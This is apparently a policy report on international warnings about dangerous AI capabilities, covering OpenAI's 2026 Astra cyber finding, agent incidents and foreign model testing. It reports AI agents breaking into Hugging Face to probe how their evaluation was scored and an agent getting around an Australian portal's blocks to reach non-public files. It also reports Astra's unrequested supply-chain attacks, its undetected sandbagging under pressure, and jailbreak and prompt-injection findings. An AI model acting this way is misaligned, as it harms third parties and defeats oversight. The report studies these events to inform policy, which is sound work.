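Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how testing fails when tests do not keep up with the models. They place dangers on a single scale and assume that testers take the highest level they detect as their estimate of a model's danger. If a model has gone past a threshold, the probability that testing misses this is

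P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from the threshold to the model's true level

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. The more good tests there are between the threshold and the model's real ability, the smaller the chance of a miss.

The examples use a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. With a sensitivity of 0.5 per unit throughout, testers have about an 8 per cent chance of never noticing that models have passed the threshold, even when the models reach the top of the scale. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to build harder tests, the chance of a miss rises to about 40 per cent. If the threshold lies in the part of the scale with few tests, the chance exceeds 80 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and the mathematical model leaves out false alarms.

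AISI's narrow cyber tasks are similarly distributed, with many short tasks, six long ones and none over 12 hours. AISI is now building harder simulations with active defences. Bova and colleagues also warn against extending past trends to decide how hard new tests should be. If danger starts to rise faster, the new tests will be too easy, and officials who rely on the old trend will notice the acceleration late.

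### Could a rule name a baseline in advance?

Under the International Health Regulations, governments already consider whether a disease outbreak is "unusual or unexpected" when deciding whether to report it. A rule for AI models could be more exact. It would have to specify the test, the tools and token limit, the models that make up the trend, the doubling time, which date to use for each model, and how far ahead of the trend a model must be to require a warning.

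That last number is hard to set because the measurements are uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 covers about 2.1 doublings, which is six months of progress on the fastest trend. If a warning were due at a lead of three months, measurement error alone could trigger one. A higher threshold would avoid many false alarms, but by the time a model was clearly a year ahead, other governments would probably have noticed.

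A state that did not want to send warnings could negotiate a rule that seemed strict but almost never applied. The easiest way would be to insist on a short doubling time. With any doubling time below about 62 days, Opus 4.6 would count as later than expected. The state could present this as caution, because it would be predicting rapid progress.

Updating the trend after every new model can make a capability gain look less unexpected. Suppose a model's time horizon is four times that of a model released eight months earlier. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, which would put the new model eight months ahead of the trend. With AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months, it would be only about six weeks ahead. AISI had good reason to revise its figure, but under a rule that always used the latest estimate, a lasting acceleration would soon count as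 normal.

The state could also choose a test on which models already score near the maximum, or accept a developer's inflated prediction as the baseline. It could encourage its companies to release many intermediate versions, each with a gain too small to report. A rival could instead ask for a trend that began in 2019, so that nearly every American model required a warning.

Several measures would make this harder. An independent body could publish the baseline each January and keep it unchanged for a year. Testers could run the old and new models under the same conditions and add up small gains since the last warning. They would also need access to unreleased models. Globaia reports that in November 2026 METR estimated Anthropic's progress on the company's own index and got a higher figure than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. A foreign government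 working from public data would have used the wrong trend.

Even with these measures, a capability jump is a weak basis for a binding duty to warn. A threshold is better where governments can describe the danger. If they had agreed to warn each other when any model took over AISI's simulated network unaided, Mythos Preview's first successful attempt would have required a warning, regardless of which trend was used as the baseline. Jumps matter most where nobody has set a threshold, as with Astra's ability to reason without writing. In those cases, the rule could require the state to consult other governments and share the result, the baseline and the test conditions, so that they can judge for themselves how surprising the result is.

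## Test results and real events as grounds for a warning: OpenAI's models in 2026

Even if governments agree on a threshold for warning each other, they must still decide how much evidence that a model has crossed it is enough, and whether to wait for an actual incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had both test results and real incidents to consider. Its tests suggested that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to attack well-defended systems on its own. Other OpenAI models had already broken into the systems of a company, Hugging Face, and into a foreign government's website. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Astra findings and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for stronger safeguards.

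### What OpenAI found, and whom it told

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In the announcement, OpenAI gave no scores and did not specify which condition Astra might meet.

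On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. It began releasing the model on 3 September, but only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities.

The evidence for the September decision was strong but not conclusive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts gave the model a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without advising it. The model broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that that version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It also took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

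Irregular, an outside security company, had less dramatic results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 tasks involving real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, while the system card describes OpenAI's experts succeeding against two. So even the finding that Astra "meets the threshold" was partly a judgement, and a cautious reader could have asked for another month of tests.

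A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release of Astra (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI did so before or around the time of its first announcement, but the official gave no date and did not say whether the company had also shared its test results. OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on further testing, without naming them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). The British institute AISI also tested the model before release.

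It is not publicly known whether the US government passed the finding to any other government. Officials elsewhere could read the public announcement on 7 August. A private notification would have been useful only if it included details OpenAI had left out, such as the type of target and the model's success rate.

### Two break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that runs a website where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They appeared to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

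Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found four days later, on 20 July, that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI disclosed their part later that month.

Astra took no part in the break-in, and OpenAI had not placed any earlier model at the Critical level. A treaty that required a warning only when a model reached that level would not have required one about the models that attacked Hugging Face.

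The Australian case began earlier but came to light later. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public medical spending in a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got around the blocks. It reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Neither the company nor the government found evidence that it had reached patient records.

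OpenAI learned of the access in August, during a review of its agents' past activity that it had begun partly because of Hugging Face. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, the company emailed a publicly listed address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

The message then moved slowly through the Australian government. Services Australia told the national cyber security centre on 15 September and the responsible minister that week, and the prime minister's office heard the following weekend (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. As far as the public record shows, the American government did not help pass on the warning.

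| | Astra test result | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding or event | 6 August | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Developer knew | 6 August | 20 July | August |
| First notice | 7 August, OpenAI to the public | 16 July, Hugging Face to the public | 10 September, OpenAI to Services Australia |
| Notice relative to release or harm | 27 days before release | 3 to 5 days after the break-in | 84 days after the access |

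Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Staff had also seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact. Kwon called this a mistake, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reported that the company had recently warned the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, after it began monitoring models in real time during training.

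### How the two kinds of evidence compare

The test result gave other governments far more time than the break-ins did, with 27 days between OpenAI's announcement and the start of the release. Any warning about the break-ins was bound to come too late for the first victim, but it can still help the next one. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and some of them could presumably close a security gap before anyone else used it.

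But the 27 days are a useful measure only if the danger begins with release, and both break-ins happened during evaluations. The model that entered the Medicare portal had not been released. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* reports that by early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during cyber security tests. A government that expects customers to misuse a model can count the days until its release, but the danger from what a model may do on its own starts when the developer first lets it use tools, perhaps before anyone has measured its abilities. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, since it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

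Real events are usually better established than test results, but not at first. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese initially said the agent might have interacted with three other websites. His deputy, Richard Marles, then said those visits appeared entirely normal (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites, some of it non-public. The company was still searching about 50 petabytes of records for further incidents, which cost more than $500,000 a day.

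Events can also go unnoticed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. If states had to warn each other only about incidents, they would still depend on developers to look for them.

Test results and real events also provide evidence about different things. Kwon described the Australian breaches as "not super sophisticated", so they revealed little about how powerful the model was. But they showed that it would get around a refusal without anyone telling it to, which a score for breaking into networks does not measure. OpenAI later built a test from the Hugging Face incident, using simulated systems that a model might attack instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards,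 GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

Astra was thus the more capable attacker and, in these tests, the better behaved. A government told only that Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model would not have known about its better behaviour. That behaviour is weaker evidence than the successful attacks, because apparent restraint in tests may not last. OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. The company also found that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

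False alarms are more likely with test results. Astra's alarm held up, although the confirmation came 25 days later from OpenAI itself. An incident report is less likely to be completely wrong, but the incident may be trivial. Marles called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". If developers sent foreign governments a notice about every agent that got past a login page, officials might miss the serious ones, especially if the notices arrived in a public mailbox.

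Australia could act on its warning because the information was specific. It started a forensic investigation and set up a task force, and its minister for government services asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. The Astra announcement named no vulnerable product, and the details of the new flaws went privately to the people who maintain the software. Other governments could patch known flaws faster and watch their networks more closely, but a government that wanted to protect its hospitals would mostly have had to wait for the new flaws to be repaired and make sure the hospitals installed the repairs.

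It would also have had to pass the warning on quickly. The email about Medicare took nine or ten days to reach the prime minister's office. At that speed, the warning would have reached the head of government about a third of the way through the 27 days before Astra's release.

The Astra test result revealed more than the Medicare notice about OpenAI's position in the AI race. By publishing it, OpenAI told every rival that it had an unreleased model that might be Critical, a level it had never assigned to a model before. The Medicare notice mostly revealed weaknesses in the company's control of its agents and in the portal's defences, which is embarrassing but of little help to a competing developer. Because OpenAI had already published the most sensitive fact about Astra, the American government would have revealed very little from 7 August onward by telling another state that the model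 might be Critical. It would have revealed much more if OpenAI had kept the finding private, or if the notification had included the methods behind it.

### Acting without proof

OpenAI had also acted without certainty in earlier cases. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks online, as High for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition of that level. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cyber security on the same basis. These were precautionary designations, in which a developer applies the safeguards for a capability level without proof that the model has reached it.

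This is a reasonable policy for a company. If the precaution proves unnecessary, some customers will have been refused needlessly, but the company can loosen its filters later. A government that has warned ten others, however, cannot take back the information it shared.

In biology, a precaution based on test scores could overstate the danger. OpenAI's High level for biology concerns a novice trying to make a known pathogen. On the company's test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48 per cent, while the 80th-percentile score among twelve experts with doctorates was 36 per cent. A novice with such a model would not necessarily be able to work like an expert, because answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying one out.

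In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or the internet alone while attempting a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the series, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group, so the models gave no measurable advantage on the most important outcome.

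The trial cannot show that the models were harmless. Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though chance could explain the differences. The participants used models from mid-2025, and Astra is much more capable. The trial also doesn't show how much a model would help someone who already has laboratory skills. It is still good evidence that a high score on a biology test does not prove that novices can now make weapons.

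The gap between a test and a real attack is smaller in cybersecurity than in biology. The browser that Astra eventually broke into was the official version that people use. A novice would have had no difficult physical work left to do, although a real attacker would still have to find a victim and avoid detection. A high score on a realistic cyber test therefore deserves a warning sooner than a high score on written biology questions.

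### Is "cannot rule out" enough?

If other governments had waited for OpenAI to be sure about Astra, they would have had two days to prepare before its release instead of 27. A hospital cannot test and install many software updates in two days. The best reason to warn on weaker evidence is that, when a model is about to reach customers, waiting for certainty leaves too little time to prepare.

One objection to issuing a warning whenever a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is that the phrase reflects the quality of the tests as well as the model. A developer that tests badly will find it hard to rule anything out, and one that doesn't test at all may never make the statement. The phrase can also become routine. OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and a government that was notified each time that the next model might be High would soon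 learn nothing from the notices.

The same uncertain finding can justify cheap precautions but not expensive ones, so the evidence needed for a warning depends partly on what the recommended precautions would cost. Suppose State B could spend $1 million on faster patching and closer monitoring, and that this would prevent $50 million of damage if the danger were real. The spending would be worthwhile if the chance of real danger were above 2 per cent. Disconnecting hospital systems at a cost of $25 million to prevent the same damage would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 50 per cent.

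"Cannot rule out" should therefore be enough for a preliminary, confidential notice if the developer has positive evidence of danger. OpenAI had such evidence on 7 August, because Astra had performed strongly in tests and experts had assessed the results. Not having run the tests would not be grounds for a notice, though the developer's government should ask why it hadn't run them. The notice should state which condition the model may have met, what testing remains, and when the sender will confirm or withdraw it. States should send one notice when a developer first approaches a level, and another only if the evidence or the level changes, so that they don't repeat the same warning for every later model.

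OpenAI's experience in Australia supports the same approach to incidents. The company could have told Services Australia in August that somebody should check the portal, even if it did not yet know everything its agent had done, and added the details later.

### Washington's restriction of June 2026

A government can also act on a capability without warning anyone. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reported that the company had unveiled them days earlier. According to Quartz (2026), officials were alarmed because researchers had identified a possible jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality in the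 roughly 90 minutes it had to comply, so it shut the models down for everyone. Cybersecurity Dive, which describes the order as an export control, reported that almost all customers lost access.

The alarm came from a possible failure of safeguards, not from an incident or a new test of what the models could do. Anthropic had known that the models were powerful when it released them, but the chance that the wrong people could use that power had changed. A rule that required a warning only when a model crossed a capability threshold would not have covered this, because the models' capabilities had stayed the same.

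There is no public evidence that Washington warned any other government about the jailbreak before or after the order, though it may have done so confidentially. The Five Eyes statement, issued ten days later, named no company or model. Foreign customers learned that something was wrong when the models stopped working.

The administration did not present the episode as part of a settled policy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in July a White House official said companies needed no federal permission to release a model and that they alone decided its timing and scope. Other governments therefore could not assume that Washington would restrict the next dangerous model, or that a generally available model had passed an American review.

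Cutting off access may have reduced the immediate danger from the jailbreak, but it also took the models away from foreign companies that might have used them to find flaws in their own software. The order did not describe how the safeguards had failed, so those companies could not check whether other models they used had the same weakness.

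## Foreign evaluators: when another country finds the danger first

A government that hears nothing from the developer's country can test the model itself. It may find a danger first, as Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. A government that finds a danger then has to decide whom to tell, and the developer's country may not believe it.

### Who tests foreign models

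For Britain's AISI, nearly every leading model is foreign. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main contact for companies that want to test their models with the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

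Chinese researchers test American models too, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory included some in its check of 18 leading models. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether two open-weight models could make a working copy of themselves, one of the dangers the Beijing scientists had named. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in 90 per cent. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves, so the result concerns ability rather than inclination.

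Nine countries and the European Union founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The United States and Britain were among them, but China was not.

### Testing with the developer's help, and without it

A developer that agrees to a test can give testers the model before release and let them turn off its filters. OpenAI describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in which AISI disabled the cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to see what the model could do without them.

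AISI had the same kind of access to GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September 2026, it reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that the real target relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the pre-release model completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers were off, so the figures do not describe the version that customers use.

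This finding complicates the good results from OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol across a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. Both results can be right, since a model that behaves well in routine programming may still overstep when it has a difficult target to attack. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's system card described outside tests with similar attacks, while its launch announcement left them out. AISI published its finding 25 days after the release began, so a foreign government that relied on AISI's post could not have prepared beforehand.

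Testing a powerful model is also risky for the tester. AISI gave Sol live internet access without telling the model exactly how it was allowed to use it, and according to OpenAI, Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI published its own account of unsanctioned behaviour in an exercise that covered seven models and 122 runs. A government that tests a foreign model badly could cause an incident that it has to report to others.

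Nobody needs permission to test an open-weight model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's parameters from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. Because CAISI didn't use the developer's service, the developer could not watch or refuse the test. However, this kind of test can start only after the model is published.

It also gives the United States an advantage. The leading Chinese developers publish many of their best models, while the strongest American models are closed, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China. A Chinese institute can download gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but has no comparable way to examine Astra. If each country warned the other only about what its own testers had found, most warnings would go from Washington to Beijing.

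### What the testers found in Chinese models

| Published | Chinese models | Tester | Main comparison models | A central result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40% on a set of cyber puzzles; GPT-5 scored 73.5% |
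| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind overall |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 21.4% on writing exploits; Mythos Preview scored 57.2% |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 to 7 months behind on cyber |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | The most cyber-capable American models | 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack; the American models averaged 28.5 |

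The September 2025 evaluation covered 19 benchmarks, and its most striking results concerned safeguards rather than ability. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers planted to divert them from their task.

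Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release. It was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The two scored the same on the cyber puzzles, though Kimi did better at exploiting known flaws, scoring 50.5 per cent against DeepSeek's 36.7.

A foreign test of DeepSeek V4 Pro corrected the developer's account of the model. DeepSeek's published results put it level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some of the tests were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained the model on those.

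To combine the tests, CAISI used a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together:

P(model solves task) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, the Chinese model would succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

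*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, covers only cyber abilities. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, including Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for models released earlier in 2025. CAISI, using different tests, also judged that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber, which makes the four-month figure more believable.

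These lags could mislead an official deciding whether to warn anyone. A model four months behind may still be able to take over a hospital's network, and if its parameters are public, far more people can use it without restrictions than can use the leading model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions, but it never refused when CAISI set it to work on building exploits. Its developer, Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu.ai. Z.ai reported no cyber benchmark results, so other governments had to get the figures from foreign testers.

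### Whom should the evaluator tell?

Suppose State C's developer offers a new model online and plans to publish its parameters in four days. State B's testing institute finds that the model can take over a simulated company network.

The developer can respond fastest, by delaying publication or training the model to refuse more requests. If it had agreed to the test, telling it the result would be routine. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quotes a minister who described AISI's work as helping developers find and fix weaknesses before wide use. But State C's developer never asked for a test. It may suspect that State B wants to slow down a competitor, or it may even treat the result as an advertisement.

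Unlike State B, State C's government can order a delay. It may also not have heard about the danger yet, in which case a warning is most useful there. But State B needs to know which official to call. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for serious incidents, but in mid-November their public statements did not say who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

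The institute is part of State B's government, so it will normally tell the government in any case. That lets State B start protecting its hospitals, but an intelligence service that learns what the model can do might prefer to use the ability itself, and so argue against telling anyone else. If State B tells its allies, they can check the result, as AISI and CAISI did when they tested Kimi K3 together.

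A public warning reaches countries that have no testing institute, and the company may take it more seriously than a private letter because it would have to explain itself to customers. But a public warning also shows attackers which model to try. Institutes that depend on developers for early access also risk losing it, because a company may be less willing to share its next model after an unwelcome publication.

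In this example, State B should tell the developer and State C's government on the same day, because only they can stop the release of the parameters. It could immediately give its allies the full result and tell the public which defences to check, but withhold the prompts and tools that made the attack work. If the model were closed and six weeks from release, State B could give the developer a few days to respond before telling anyone outside its own government.

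### An open-weight model cannot be recalled

The Kimi K3 case was close to this example. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. On 23 July, the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 had finished the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. But on a test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which was the most serious outcome. The strongest American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

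The institutes did not say whether they had told Moonshot or Beijing before they published. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot then went ahead with the release. That may have been reasonable, since four publicly released closed models had already finished the same attack and the simulated network had no active defenders, but it cannot be undone. A company that finds a problem in a closed model can add filters, ban users or withdraw it, but once a model's parameters are public, anyone can remove the safeguards and run a copy unmonitored.

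Four days is probably too short for a foreign government to repeat the tests and persuade a company to wait. A state that wanted such warnings to work would have to accept them on preliminary evidence and ask its developers to leave a longer gap between offering a model online and publishing it.

The gap between closed and open models also limits the value of warnings about closed ones. AISI calls this gap "preparation time" because defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. When State A warns others about its developer's closed model, they can expect an open-weight model of similar ability about four to seven months later if the recent gap holds. AISI does not assume the gap will hold for the larger gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On this one simulation, though, Kimi K3 succeeded once, about three and a half months after Anthropic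 announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish.

The attacks are also getting cheaper. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions on open-weight models may only move the danger elsewhere, though some people will take such figures as a reason to stop releasing these models altogether. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so open-weight models are one of their few ways to avoid depending on foreign companies. If governments cut off this supply without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to informal channels that are harder to monitor. Gomes also notes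 that researchers have stripped the safeguards from closed models with a little extra training through the developer's own service. This weakens the contrast between open and closed models, but the developer of a closed model can still end the service. A state that receives a warning may have hospitals using the same model to find flaws in their own systems, so advice to avoid the model could leave them worse defended.

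### Would a rival believe the finding?

Two days before the Kimi K3 assessment appeared, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could impose sanctions on foreign developers that stole from American ones. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’* reports that he was referring to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A researcher at a Chinese trade institute replied in Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* that American politicians were making "groundless claims" out of anxiety about China's progress. The assessment covered cyber abilities, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested in its headline that distillation might explain the model's weaker results. A reader in Beijing could easily have taken the assessment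 and the sanctions threat as part of one campaign.

On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and the US cyber security agency made the accusation formal, saying that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, potentially "with Chinese government awareness", The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reported. China again called the charge groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. CAISI had tested models from two of the companies named.

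CAISI's position makes this worse because it belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also runs American export controls. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The evaluation also covered prices and how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, so a Chinese official looking for a safety warning would have had to separate it from arguments for buying American AI.

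The results are less one-sided than Lutnick's account of them. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. It also found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. Testers who only wanted to discredit Chinese models would probably have left these findings out. CAISI also reproduced some of the developers' own scores first, to make sure it was running the models properly.

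In October, Bessent told Axios that he thought the Chinese government "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are," according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. If he was right, this is the clearest case for foreign evaluators, because Beijing would have learned about its own companies' models from abroad. Z.ai has published no cyber results, which fits his account, but a company can know more than it publishes, and Bessent offered no evidence about what Chinese officials had known. He also represented Washington in the AI talks, and had threatened Chinese developers with sanctions before telling Beijing that their models were dangerous.

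Chinese commentators objected more directly to a later claim. On 12 November, Bessent said that a Chinese model was behind cyberattacks that turned off refrigerators in 150 French grocery stores. French authorities had blamed them on Iran's Revolutionary Guard three days earlier. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026) quotes a Chinese professor who called for objective evidence and technical analysis. The objection is fair, whatever the interests of the state newspaper that printed it, because Bessent gave no public technical evidence. *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (International Business Times, 2026) also described the claim as not independently substantiated.

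About a week later he went further, saying in an interview that any AI-based attack seen today came from Chinese models and that America's best defence was to keep its own laboratories ahead (Folha de Pernambuco, *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*). The first claim is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out. Such statements make it easier for Beijing to dismiss careful findings from CAISI.

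A rival is more likely to believe a result it can reproduce. This is easier with an open-weight model, because Chinese engineers can run the same parameters that CAISI ran. The test of 41 browser flaws is public, so they could repeat that part of the Kimi K3 assessment without help from Washington, but they could not repeat CAISI's private tests. For a closed American model, Chinese officials would lack the model and often the test as well.

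### Testing together

Joint testing would ease some of this distrust. Britain and America tested Kimi K3 together, but the backing of a close American ally probably does little to persuade Beijing. In the international network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The exercise was useful practice at running the same test in different places, but none of those subjects would prompt a warning.

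The United States and China have so far talked about sharing testing methods. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each country could adopt the other's methods without sharing any of its test results.

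As a modest next step, CAISI and a Chinese institute could test the same two open-weight models, one from each country, and compare their scores. Neither side would have to reveal an unpublished model. Ten attempts at a simulated attack with GLM-5.2 would cost less than $500, so both institutes could afford the tests. Choosing which tests to share would be harder. An institute that shares a realistic simulation of a company network reveals what its side knows about attacking one, and a developer that gets the tasks can train its next model on them. The institutes could begin with public tests built from flaws that software makers have already fixed.

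If the two institutes had already obtained the same score on the same model in such an exercise, they could more easily trace a later disagreement to the model, the tools or the number of attempts. Chinese officials who received a warning from CAISI could then ask their own engineers to check it with a test whose results both sides already trusted. The exercise would not, however, give China access to closed American models, where the most advanced abilities usually appear first.

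## Arms control and accident treaties: what states have agreed to declare

Governments that hesitate to exchange AI test results have long exchanged sensitive information about missiles, laboratories, reactor accidents and disease outbreaks. The agreements below differ in what a state must disclose and, above all, in how early it must do so.

| Agreement | What a state declares | When | What it may keep secret | How others can check |
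|---|---|---|---|---|
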